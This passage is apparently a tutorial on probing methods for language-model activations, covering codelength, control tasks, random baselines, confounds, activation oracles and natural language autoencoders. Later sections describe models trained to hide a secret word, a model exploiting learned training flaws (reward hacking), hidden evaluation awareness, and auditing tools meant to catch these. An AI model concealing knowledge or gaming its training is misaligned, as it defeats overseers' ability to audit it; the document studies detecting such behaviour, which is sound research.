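L = KL(β‖α) − E_β[Σⱼ log₂ q_w(yⱼ | hⱼ)]

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the probe, and the second is the number needed to encode the labels. Training removes hidden units that add more bits to the first term than they save in the second. At layer 1, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, while the control probe kept 272 and 260. The codelengths were 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the control, close to the results of the online code. The online code is easier to use because the evaluator can keep an ordinary probe and train it on larger and larger subsets.

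Codelength also depended less on the choice of settings than accuracy did. Voita and Titov tried ten probe sizes at layer 0. Accuracy was higher for the control labels than for the real tags with eight of them, but the real tags had the shorter code with all ten. Changing the random seed could reverse the ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy, while codelength consistently ranked layer 1 ahead.

So codelength puts layer 1 back ahead of layer 2, the order that selectivity had reversed. Layer 1 has the shorter code for real tags, but layer 2 has the larger gap between real and control codelengths. Layer 1 is therefore the better choice for an evaluator who wants to know where tags are easiest to learn, and layer 2 for one who wants to know where memorising words is least likely to explain the result.

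A short codelength does not prove that the model computed the property. Codelength penalises solutions that are complicated or slow to learn, but a probe with a hidden layer could quickly learn a simple function, such as XOR, by itself. The evaluator should report the probe's architecture and a control codelength alongside the main result.

*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) combined the two methods to study Chronos, a model for forecasting time series. It counted a probe as selective only if the probe shortened the code for the real task and did not compress the control labels at all. Voita and Titov's probes would have failed this test because they compressed the control labels about tenfold at layer 1. The test suits data with no recurring items that a probe could memorise. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*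 (2026) extends online coding to fine-tuning, which a later section covers.

### Plotting accuracy against complexity

Selectivity combines two numbers into one, and an evaluator has to choose a probe before reporting it. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) proposed training many probes and plotting each one's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate.

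Hewitt and Liang's tagging results illustrate this if control accuracy stands in for complexity. The rank-10 linear probe is on the frontier, with 64.0% control accuracy and 97.0% real accuracy, and so is the full linear probe, with 71.2% and 97.2%. The 10-unit network is not, because the full linear probe matches its real accuracy with lower control accuracy. The two 1,000-unit networks are at the far end of the frontier. Moving from the full linear probe to the network with dropout raises control accuracy by 22 points but real accuracy by only 0.3, so almost all the readable information about tags was available to simple probes.

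Pimentel and colleagues measured the complexity of linear probes by the rank of the weight matrix and by its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. For networks, they shuffled the labels of individual tokens and counted how many of the shuffled labels the probe could memorise in its training set. This works for token-level labels because the probe does not have to predict random labels on new data. For each combination of task, language and representation, they trained 50 networks with up to five hidden layers. To compare whole frontiers, they calculated the hypervolume, the area under the frontier up to a fixed limit on complexity.

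The plots show that considering only a probe's simplicity can mislead an evaluator. The simplest linear probes did better with arbitrary codes for words than with BERT's vectors, although nobody believes that such codes contain more grammar. A very simple probe can use little besides word identity, which is often enough for tagging. A lookup table that gave each word its most common tag scored 86% in English and between 72% and 87% across five languages.

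Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommended harder tasks. In the table, both tasks use memorised shuffled labels as the measure of complexity. In parsing, the probe has to find the whole tree of grammatical links in a sentence:

| Language | Tagging: fastText | Tagging: BERT | Parsing: fastText | Parsing: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Finnish | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
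| Basque | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Turkish | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Marathi | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

BERT had little or no advantage over fastText's context-free vectors on tagging. On parsing, it had a clear advantage in four languages but not in Marathi, so a harder task does not guarantee one.

The frontier lets readers apply their own limit on complexity instead of accepting the evaluator's choice. But its shape depends on how complexity is measured, and which of two probes counts as simpler can change with the measure. Pimentel and colleagues make the same objection to the variational code, since a different agreed distribution over weights would favour different probes. They recommend publishing the curves along with the hypervolume, because a single number doesn't show where one representation overtakes another.

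### Models with random weights

In a control task, evaluators train the probe on the same model but with randomised labels. They can also randomise the model's weights and keep the original labels. If a probe tags words as well on the random model as on the trained one, training has not made the tags any easier for that probe to read.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Using an analysis that was common at the time, they found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The 2025 paper runs a similar test on a fully randomised BERT with 300 film reviews, and a simple probe still predicts above chance whether a review is positive. Random layers scramble their input but keep some information about it, so a probe can still detect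 words such as "awful".

Passing such a test is therefore a minimum requirement. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the network probe scored 97.1% on the untrained model and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer. Judged by accuracy alone, ELMo's training appears to have added nothing. But the control task showed that the probe could memorise words much more easily from the untrained model.

Voita and Titov measured how much of the benefit of context requires training. They kept ELMo's trained word vectors, replaced the weights of the later layers with random matrices, and compared online codelengths on several tasks. The last column gives the share of the saving at layer 1, relative to word vectors alone, that the random layers already provided:

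| Task | Word vectors | Random layer 1 | Trained layer 1 | Saving without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 175 kilobits | 106 | 74 | 68% |
| Parts of speech | 462 kilobits | 294 | 192 | 62% |
| Types of phrase | 1,149 kilobits | 1,081 | 570 | 12% |
| Who did what to whom | 381 kilobits | 365 | 212 | 9% |

Layers with random weights mix neighbouring words into each vector, which gives a probe most of the information it needs to predict tags and relations. Identifying a phrase or a participant's role depended much more on what ELMo had learned, so an evaluator who tested only tagging would have underestimated the effect of training.

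The evaluator should compare the pretrained model with several untrained copies and report the spread, because scores vary between random draws. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) compared pretrained models of electrical brain activity with untrained copies. The untrained version did as well or better for three of six models on classifying sleep stages, and for three of six on recognising emotion. But two random draws of the same model differed by 0.030 on average, and in one case by 0.115 (0.857 against 0.741), so an advantage of 0.02 over a single untrained copy could easily be luck.

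The choice of weights to randomise also changes what the comparison tests. Randomising all of them tests the architecture and the input together. Keeping the trained word vectors, as Voita and Titov did, isolates what the later layers learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests resetting one block at a time and using partly trained versions of the model, which can show where and when a property became readable.

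A model may have learned something from training even if probes score about the same on an untrained copy. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network trained to generate molecules. Probes on an untrained copy scored within 0.036 of those on the trained network for every chemical property, including 0.581 against 0.586 for drug-likeness. Yet only the trained network could design promising molecules that chemists could make. The study concluded that its probes were insensitive to what training had achieved.

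A probe that does better on a trained model than on a random one may still have computed the last step itself. For example, training might separate two features more cleanly, so that a probe with a hidden layer can compute their XOR from the trained vectors but not from the random ones. The random baseline is most convincing when the probe is simple and the property takes several steps to compute. *Inside the Loop* (2026) used linear probes on a small model that had learned to follow chains of links. On an untrained copy, the same probes stayed within 0.008 of chance.

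### What random labels cannot catch

Hewitt and Liang's control task detects one shortcut, in which the probe recognises a word and recalls its label. It misses a probe that is bad at memorising but learns a general rule, such as XOR. High selectivity is therefore weaker evidence that the representation encodes the property than *Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests.

The control can also be too easy to pass. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer while the language model was still reasoning. An attentive probe reached 87.98% accuracy and a linear probe 31.85%. When trained on random labels, the attentive probe did no better than chance, as any probe would on new questions, however much it can compute. *Reasoning Theater* took the chance-level accuracy as evidence that the probe reads information instead of computing the answer, but a probe that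 solved the questions itself would have given the same result.

In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), the results of a shuffled-label control barely varied between models. The probes sorted each model's inputs into three classes, according to the evidence the inputs contained. Across 13 language models, accuracy ranged from 69% to 91% with real labels and from 32.6% to 34.1% with shuffled labels. The control rules out some mistakes, such as test labels leaking into the training data, but it does not measure the probe's capacity.

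A probe trained to count the letters in words could memorise the answers if the same words appeared in both training and test data, because the number of times "r" occurs in "strawberry" never changes. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which used linear probes to study how language models count letters, argued that its task did not need a control because knowing which word it is gives a probe no basis for the count. That is true for words the probe has never seen. Keeping the test words out of training would therefore address the risk of memorisation better than this argument does.

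It is also unclear whether control tasks add anything to the information gain described earlier, which compares a representation with a poorer one instead of changing the labels. Zhu and Rudzicz found that the two criteria lead to similar choices of probe. With a multilingual version of BERT, probes did best on both criteria when trained with a light penalty on the weights and for at least 24,000 steps. Without the penalty, probes with a hidden layer of about 40 to 80 units did better on both than much larger networks or a linear probe. An evaluator can therefore use either criterion to detect a probe that is far too big, even though the two are only weakly correlated.

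Zhu and Rudzicz's proof that the criteria are nearly equivalent assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation. Hewitt and Liang's labels violate this assumption because each label depends on a word that can be identified from the vector, which is how a probe could predict 92.8% of them. The proof better fits labels drawn separately for every example, but those labels can't be used to detect memorisation on new data.

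### Control labels for whole prompts

Evaluators of current models often want one label for a whole prompt, such as whether a request is harmful. Prompts rarely repeat word for word, so the evaluator has to work out what else from the training data could recur in the test data and let the probe recall a memorized label.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained probes with 1,024 hidden units to predict the answers to 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital, on six language models. Each input appeared in eight wordings, and Nadaf held out every wording of about a fifth of the inputs for testing. To check whether the probes had learned the tasks themselves, Nadaf ran a control in which each input received a random answer from the same task, with the same answer for all eight wordings. A prediction counted as a success if the correct answer was among the probe's ten most likely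 tokens.

Of the probes, 591 scored at least 95% on their training data. On new inputs, 165 of these scored at least 50%, but the other 426 (72%) scored below 10%, so they had learned almost nothing that carried over. Nadaf presents this as the kind of failure that control tasks are meant to detect, but splitting the data by input was enough to reveal it. If Nadaf had split the prompts at random, the training data would have included other wordings of the test inputs, and many of these probes might have looked successful.

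The control labels revealed a different error in the task of naming an object's usual colour. The probes scored 82% to 88% on new inputs in all six models, and without the control Nadaf would have reported six false discoveries. But the control probes scored 88% to 99%. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could succeed by including all of them in its ten guesses.

Nadaf required a selectivity (task score minus control score) of at least 5 points, but on three of the six models the control score was above 95%, so even a perfect probe would have failed. Failing the test therefore did not show that the colours were missing. Nadaf nevertheless counted colour on one of these models among the cases that no decoder could read. Scoring only the probe's top guess would have left room for a real difference between the task and control scores.

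The successes are more informative. On one version of Gemma, the probe correctly identified a word's first letter 91% of the time, compared with 35% for the control. The estimate is rough because each test set had only 12 to 19 different inputs, and Nadaf reported the result from the best of up to 21 layers without using separate data to choose the layer.

Other studies have assigned random labels to whatever recurs in their data. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, probed for how often a word follows the previous one or two words. A probe could memorise those combinations, so they gave each pair or triple of words its own random value. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gave each question in a visual test one random answer letter.

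A probe trained on states from a chain of reasoning can predict their labels partly from their position in the chain. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would let the model recover an answer when patched into another run. Early states succeeded more often, so position helped predict success. One control gave every state at a position the same random label, to measure how well a probe could do using position alone. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. This preserved each position's success rate, so a probe could beat that control only by distinguishing successful states from failed ones at the same position.

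*Refit the Probe* (2026) created a control for labels that change along a sequence by swapping whole series of labels between sequences, using ten random permutations. On a bracket-matching task, the control accuracies stayed between 24.2% and 24.3%, almost exactly the accuracy expected from position alone, while the real probes reached 100%.

| What recurs in the test data | Control label | What a high control score means |
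|---|---|---|
| Words, or short runs of words | One random label for each word, pair or triple | The probe can memorise them |
| A question in several wordings | One random label per question, fixed in every wording | The probe can recognise the question, or the score rewards guessing common labels |
| Positions in a chain of reasoning | One random label per position | The probe can detect position |
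| Positions with different success rates | Real labels, shuffled within each position | Success rates by position are enough for a high score |
| Labels that change along a sequence | Whole series of labels, swapped between sequences | The usual pattern of labels is enough for a high score |

Suppose an evaluator has 500 requests, each in eight wordings, and wants to probe for harmfulness. For the control, the evaluator should randomly label each request "harmful" or "harmless", in the same proportions as the real labels, and use that label for all eight wordings. The evaluator should first put some wordings of each request in the training set and the others in the test set. The control score then measures how well the probe can recognise a request and recall its label. Next, the evaluator should keep all the wordings of some requests for testing. The control score should now fall to the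 level expected from label frequencies alone. If it does not, something is leaking between the two sets. The evaluator should report the real probe's score on these unseen requests.

The control probe should read the same layer as the real one and have the same training time and weight penalty, and the evaluator should redraw the random control labels several times. Even with these controls, a probe can still use a real regularity that has nothing to do with harm. If the harmful requests all mention weapons and the harmless ones never do, a probe that detects mentions of weapons will succeed on new requests and fail on the control labels, as a good probe would.

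## Ruling out answers that come from the input text

An example's length, format or source, like its wording, can happen to match its label. A probe that relies on any of these features passes a control task without memorising anything. Making the probe smaller does not help, since a linear probe can often read them easily.

### A perfect score on the wrong question

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked whether the language model Qwen3-14B has distinct internal states for three kinds of reasoning: deduction (applying rules), induction (generalising from cases) and abduction (finding the best explanation). As is common, they used a different benchmark for each kind, taking 250 questions from each. A linear probe on the vector of the last prompt token identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy at layer 32 of 40.

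A second probe identified the benchmark, also with 100% accuracy. This result was almost inevitable because each kind of reasoning had its own benchmark. The deductive questions came with passages of context, the inductive ones were about science, and the abductive ones offered two answers instead of four. When Sahoo and colleagues dropped the two-answer questions, the probe still separated the other two kinds almost perfectly, so the number of answers was not the only clue.

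They then used a regression to predict each vector from the question's benchmark, its number of answers and the length of the model's response. They subtracted each prediction from its vector and trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing, and they concluded that format explained the entire separation.

That conclusion goes further than the test allows. Subtracting the effect of the benchmark leaves all three benchmarks, and so all three kinds of reasoning, with nearly the same average vector. When the class averages are equal, a linear probe trained on cross-entropy does best with all its weights at zero, as in the XOR example. Accuracy would therefore have fallen to about chance even if Qwen had a perfect internal marker for deduction. Sahoo and colleagues concede that the subtraction may have removed genuine signal, and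 they leave to future work a milder version that removes only the effects of the number of answers and the response length. Their experiment does show that data collected this way cannot separate reasoning from format.

### Matched examples

The best remedy is to collect examples that differ in the property under test and in as little else as possible. An evaluator studying reasoning could write a deductive and an abductive question about the same passage, with the same number of answers. An evaluator studying harm could pair a request for instructions to build a weapon with a request for the history of that weapon.

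Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, matched examples in this way to study models that use tools such as search or booking systems. They tested whether a model's activations reveal, before it writes anything, what a query requires. They sorted queries into eight classes using three yes-or-no properties: whether the query needs outside information, whether the information needs processing, and whether the query asks for a change in the outside world, such as a booking. They used a language model to generate 210 families of eight queries, one per class, with each family sharing one scenario. They kept each family within a single split of the data and reserved five of the 25 subject areas for testing.

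Matching removes only the differences the designer thought of, and in this study it covered only half of the 1,600 training queries. The rest came from existing benchmarks or were generated by a language model to fill gaps, and some classes were associated with particular benchmarks. The evaluator therefore also needs to measure how well the text alone predicts the label.

### Input-only baselines

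An input-only baseline learns from the same labelled examples as the probe but receives the text instead of the activations. The probe could have reached the baseline's accuracy by using surface features of the text. A bag-of-words baseline counts words and ignores their order. An n-gram baseline also counts short runs of words or letters. A sentence-embedding baseline uses a vector from a separate model built for comparing texts.

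Choo and colleagues ran all three, first on ordinary queries and then on 220 deliberately misleading ones. One misleading query mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a need to look up live inventory, but the query itself gives the number it asks for. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Predictor | Ordinary queries, all three properties right | Misleading queries, all three right | Misleading queries, targeted property right |
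|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes on activations | 94.0% | 60.5% | 79.1% |
| Bag of words | 83.3% | 38.6% | 61.8% |
| N-grams | 86.0% | 35.9% | 62.3% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% | 62.3% |

On ordinary queries, a word count came within 11 points of the probes, so most of the probes' accuracy there is no evidence about the model. The misleading queries are more informative. On the property each query was designed to disguise, the probes beat the baselines by about 17 points, so they had access to information the baselines missed. But the probes' accuracy on all three properties fell by a third, so they may have relied partly on the same cues. They were most accurate, at 97.3%, in detecting whether a query asks for a change in the world. The labelling rule for that property is based on the literal verb, such as "book" or "find", so a probe could do well by detecting verbs.

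The baselines also cast doubt on another of the study's findings. When Choo and colleagues gave four models four worked examples and asked them to classify the ordinary queries in words, the models got all three properties right only 54% to 69% of the time. The probes did better, and the paper's title refers to this gap. But the bag-of-words classifier, which has no access to any language model's knowledge, also beat every model's written answers, by 14 to 29 points. Like the probes, it had learned from 1,600 labelled queries, so much of the gap may come from the extra training examples rather than from knowledge that the models failed to express.

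Beating these baselines does not show that the information was missing from the text. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, had screened the misleading queries by predicting their labels from the text alone. The evaluator should choose the strongest baseline that still counts as superficial for the question, and name it.

### Removing known confounds

If the evaluator cannot collect better data, they can subtract the effect of a known confound, as Sahoo and colleagues did. Let f be a list of unwanted features, such as length and number of answers. A regression on the training examples finds the matrix M that best predicts each vector h from f, and the probe then reads only the remainder:

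r = h − Mf

This works only if the confound varies within each class. If every harmful request is long and every harmless one is short, subtracting length also subtracts harm, and the evaluator needs new data. If harmful requests are only longer on average, the subtraction removes some of the signal for harm, so the new score tends to be too low. It can also be too high, because linear regression doesn't remove nonlinear traces of length. Testing the probe separately on short, medium and long requests is a useful check, because a probe that relies on length will do much worse within each group than on the whole set.

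### Conditional probing

Subtracting a baseline's score from the probe's can mislead, because the two may succeed on different parts of the problem. Conditional probing measures what the representation adds for a predictor that already has the baseline. If B is the baseline's features, such as word counts, and V is the family of allowed probes, the usable information that R adds about the label T is

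I_V(R→T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R)

The evaluator trains one probe on B and another on B and R together, then subtracts the second probe's cross-entropy on new examples from the first's. The first probe receives zeros in place of R, so both probes have the same number of inputs.

Suppose a label has four equally likely classes, formed from two independent facts: whether a request mentions a weapon and whether its writer intends harm. The label's entropy is 2 bits. Word counts reveal only the first fact and the representation reveals only the second, so each leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The difference between their scores is therefore zero, which wrongly suggests that the representation adds nothing to the word counts. Conditional probing instead measures how much uncertainty the representation removes once the word counts are known, which is 1 bit here. It would be zero if the representation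 revealed only the mention of a weapon.

The result depends on B as well as V. If B is word counts, the representation gets credit for everything that word counts miss, including simple facts about word order. But if B is the whole text and V contains every possible predictor, the result is always zero, because the model computes its activations from the text.

### Prompts that decide the result

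The prompts used to build a probe can introduce a confound even if the test examples are sound. Researchers often build difference-of-means probes for evaluation awareness by contrasting prompts that announce a test with ordinary prompts. They then measure how well new examples separate along the probe's direction, and sometimes compare this separation across models.

Noël (*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, 2026) wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six ways to present it as ordinary use, then paired them around identical task text to make 36 versions of the same probe. Noël applied these to four sizes of Qwen2.5 and correlated the scores with model size. For three versions that announced the test in the same words and differed only in the ordinary prompt, the correlations were +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. Of all 36 correlations, 21 were positive and 15 negative. Two earlier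 studies had disagreed about whether the score rises or falls with model size, and both results fell within the range of these 36. Four models are few for a correlation, but results in two other model families also ranged from clearly negative to almost +1.

The choice of model accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in scores. Much more came from models responding differently to the same change of wording, so testing on more examples would hardly help. On a scale where 1 means a perfectly reliable comparison of models, a comparison using one wording scored 0.018. Unlimited test examples would raise that to 0.021, and unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. Directions built from different wordings also differed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.37, compared with 0.9995 for two directions built from the same wording but different examples.

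The test set also had a format problem, because its "testing" examples were artificial multiple-choice questions while its "deployment" examples were real user requests. Noël found that a direction built to carry no information about evaluation still reproduced a substantial part of each published score.

None of this shows that models fail to represent being tested, and Noël does not claim that it does. The 0.8% figure comes from four related models with at most 7 billion parameters, which may not differ much in evaluation awareness. Even so, an evaluator who wants to compare models should vary the wording of both kinds of prompt and report the score for each combination.

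### Language models that read activations

The largest probes in use are language models that take another model's activations as input and describe them in words. An evaluator can ask such a probe new questions without training a new one, but the probe may answer from its own knowledge or by guessing well, rather than from the activations.

An activation oracle answers questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made one by training LoRA adapters on a copy of the target model. The oracle's prompt contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens. After the second layer, each placeholder's vector h receives one of the target's vectors, v, scaled to the same length as h:

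h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The training set had about a million examples. Some were questions about the target's instructions, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the ones the activations came from. Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracle on models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations.

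Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. A natural language autoencoder does not, as Anthropic's Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two models that start as copies of the target. The verbaliser turns an activation vector h into a written description z, and the reconstructor turns z back into a vector ĥ. Training reduces the average squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

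FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean vector)

Unmodified copies of the target model produced nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first fine-tuned both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text each vector came from. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6 to 0.8.

The autoencoder's descriptions can help find faulty training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned that language long before the model used it, which helped Anthropic find training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

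### Recovered text and the reader's own knowledge

A reader may reconstruct the input text from the activations, which researchers call text inversion, and then answer from that text. It may also answer from what it learned in training. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested for both in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They use "privileged information" to mean information available from a model's internal state but not from its inputs and outputs.

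They began with questions from earlier studies of such readers, such as what currency a country uses, and gave an ordinary copy of the model the text instead of the activations. These are the average accuracies over six kinds of question:

| Input | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, with a trained reader | 64% | 61% |
| Activations, with an untrained reader | 38% | 27% |
| Text only, with an untrained model | 64% | 68% |

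The activations gave no overall advantage. Li and colleagues also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, then gave the reconstructions to an ordinary copy of Llama. That copy also averaged 64%, so the trained reader could have achieved its score by recovering the input text and answering from it.

Li and colleagues tested whether the reader was answering from its own knowledge by training the target on biographies of invented people. When each person's details fitted the stereotypes suggested by the name, the trained reader named the person's country correctly 72% of the time. When they shuffled the details among the people, the reader was right 3% of the time, and its answers still matched the original stereotypes better than the facts the target had learned. When the details were also invented, it scored zero.

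They also ran the test in reverse, with a reader that had learned invented facts and a target that had not. A faithful reader would have had nothing to report, but this one averaged 27% accuracy over six attributes, compared with 24% when the target had learned the facts too. Lucky guesses explain part of both figures, because each attribute had at most ten possible answers, but whether the target had learned the facts made no visible difference.

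A score of zero could also mean that the facts were not in the activations the reader received. Karvonen and colleagues make a similar point about their own version of the test. Their targets answered open questions about the invented people correctly more than 80% of the time but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so the knowledge was fragile. With shuffled details, their oracles averaged about 14% on three open-weight models, compared with about 5% for untrained readers. They scored 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles were still wrong most of the time, but they had never seen these facts and the prompts gave only a name, so the extra correct answers are good evidence that some privileged information gets through.

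### Later tests of activation oracles

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the released oracles for Qwen3 in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. They gave the target model either a complete problem or one with essential information missing, and collected 54 neutral phrases that appeared in its reasoning in both cases. The model's state should have differed between the two cases even though the words were the same. The oracle gave the same classification for 53 of the 54 phrases.

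They also asked the oracle why the model was about to change its line of reasoning. About 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific. After they removed the cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, about 5% remained. When they asked about topics that Qwen3 censors, the oracle's answers sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. The oracle had started as a copy of Qwen3, so the facts were already in its weights, and its training had apparently weakened its refusals.

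Some of the failures came from how people used the oracles. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that the Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to everything. On a test for flattery, the oracle's accuracy was therefore only 50%, but its relative confidence in "Yes" and "No" separated the cases well, with an AUC of 0.83. When explaining a change of reasoning, the oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with one vector and 2.10 with 50. The higher score was better than that of a model that had the full text.

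Bauer and colleagues also trained a model the same way as an oracle but gave it the text instead of the activations. It performed about as well as the oracle, though they consider this result too uncertain to count as strong evidence. They add that a tie would matter less for testing whether a particular vector contains the information than for only monitoring the model. The oracles they trained for specific tasks matched linear probes but never clearly beat them.

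### The autoencoder's own checks

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five of their accuracy tests. They use the tests to compare versions of the autoencoder, not to show that it reveals anything unique. They found some text inversion, in which descriptions quoted the input word for word. Complete inversion was impossible because descriptions had fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts could be longer. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly affected reconstruction, so the two models were probably not passing information in a hidden code.

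Many of the descriptions' specific claims about the input were false, though their general themes were more often right. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* shows that good reconstruction does not prevent this. Researchers trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's usual summaries and the other from deliberately false ones. After training, the first had an FVE of 0.70 and the second 0.68, although 99.3% of the second one's claims about the text were implausible. The second probably scored so well because even the false summaries usually quoted the text's last word correctly, and an autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about the last word reached 0.67. Reinforcement learning also cut the normal autoencoder's share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%. Anthropic's larger autoencoder was more accurate, but FVE alone is weak evidence that a description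 is true.

Anthropic wanted the autoencoder to detect when Claude Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. To check whether it could, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. The autoencoder's descriptions then mentioned testing less often or equally often for all eleven. But an autoencoder that recovered the prompt and made its own judgment about whether it looked like a test would give the same result. Their other check is harder to explain this way, because the prompts stayed the same. They added a direction for evaluation awareness to the model's activations, and mentions of testing rose in all six evaluations they tried.

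In another trial, an automated auditor used an autoencoder to find out why a model behaved oddly. The model had learned about a fictitious study of flaws in AI training and was exploiting those flaws. The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the study, but the autoencoder had started as a copy of the model, so it had learned about the study too. If the auditor is only looking for hidden knowledge, it may not matter which copy the knowledge comes from. To claim that the model was representing the study at a particular word, the auditor would need to rule out that the autoencoder had drawn on its own knowledge of the study.

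### Controls for language-model readers

| Control | What the evaluator does | How to interpret the result |
|---|---|---|
| No activations | Asks the same questions with the activations left out, or replaced by vectors from unrelated text | If the score stays the same, the reader is using its own knowledge or guessing from the question |
| Text only | Gives the target's input to an ordinary copy of the reader, and to one with the same training | If either matches the reader, the task does not require activations |
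| Same words, different context | Compares vectors from identical words that follow different text | If the answers never change, the reader is probably relying on the words themselves |
| Facts only the target holds | Trains the target, but not the reader, on invented facts, and leaves them out of the prompt | A score clearly above guessing shows that the reader conveys the target's knowledge |

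In the same-words control, a changed answer is weaker evidence than it looks, because a word's vector also carries information about the text before it. Jakkli and colleagues edited earlier steps in the target's reasoning. They found that whenever the oracle correctly updated its answer, it repeated a keyword from just before the tested words.

For invented facts, the evaluator should first use a linear probe to check that the facts can be read from the vectors the reader will receive. If the probe succeeds and the reader fails, the fault is probably in the reader. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) similarly distinguishes between a concept that is present in the activations and one that an oracle can put into words. In its experiments with models trained to hide a word, an oracle built on the model under test rarely recovered that model's own word. An evaluator who suspects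 concealment should therefore also try a reader built from a different copy of the model, and should not treat one oracle's failure to report a concept as evidence that the concept is absent.

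## Checking that the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can read a property correctly, without relying on memorised labels or surface features of the text, even if what it reads has no effect on the model's behaviour. Suppose a vector has two coordinates, p and q, that both record whether a request is harmful, and the later layers use only q to determine whether the model refuses. A linear probe could rely on p alone and be right every time. Setting p to zero would then make the probe fail without changing any of the model's refusals.

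*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adopts three conditions for saying that an internal state represents a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. A probe tests only the first condition, even if it copies the architecture of the model's next component. To test the second, the evaluator has to change the state and see what happens to the output.

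### Removing, adding and swapping

Let w be the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1, so that w·h is the position of the vector h along the probe's direction. The evaluator can change that position in three ways and then run the rest of the model on the new vector:

| Test | New vector | Expected result if the model uses a harm direction |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | h − (w·h)w | The model stops telling harmful requests from harmless ones |
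| Add | h + αw | The model starts refusing harmless requests |
| Swap | h + (w·h_s − w·h)w, where h_s comes from another request | The model treats the first request as it would the second |

Almost any change to a vector can disturb a model, so the evaluator should repeat each test with several random directions, making the random changes as large as the real one. Removing a random direction from a 4,096-dimensional vector typically changes it by only 1/64 of its length, while removing the probe's direction may change it much more.

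Adding a direction can also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with whether the model represents the property. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied 50 concepts in four language models. They showed that a small step v changes the total probability of the words that express a concept by approximately

σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

Here Jv is the change the step makes to the scores of all possible next tokens, and r is 1 for the concept's words and 0 for all others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The step therefore has little effect on the probability of the concept's words if the later layers make little use of v, if those words don't fit the context, or if v promotes other words.

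The second factor equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the current probability of the concept's words. It is 0.5 when P is one half and 0.01 when P is 1 in 10,000, so the same step can have a fiftieth of the effect in the second case. Evaluators should therefore test a refusal direction on requests that the model might refuse or answer.

Shafran and Geva also found that the models' outputs were sensitive to only about 1% of the available dimensions, and that these dimensions changed with the context. Compared with random directions, outputs were 38% more sensitive to linear probes' directions and 90% more sensitive to differences of class means. When they restricted probes to the sensitive directions, the median steering effect rose by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and detection accuracy fell by only 3%. The best direction for detecting a concept may therefore be a poor one for testing whether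 the model uses it.

Some ordinary probes find directions that control behaviour. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* trained linear probes to predict which of two tasks a model would choose. Moving Gemma-3-27B's activations along the probe's direction changed the model's choices.

### Amnesic probing

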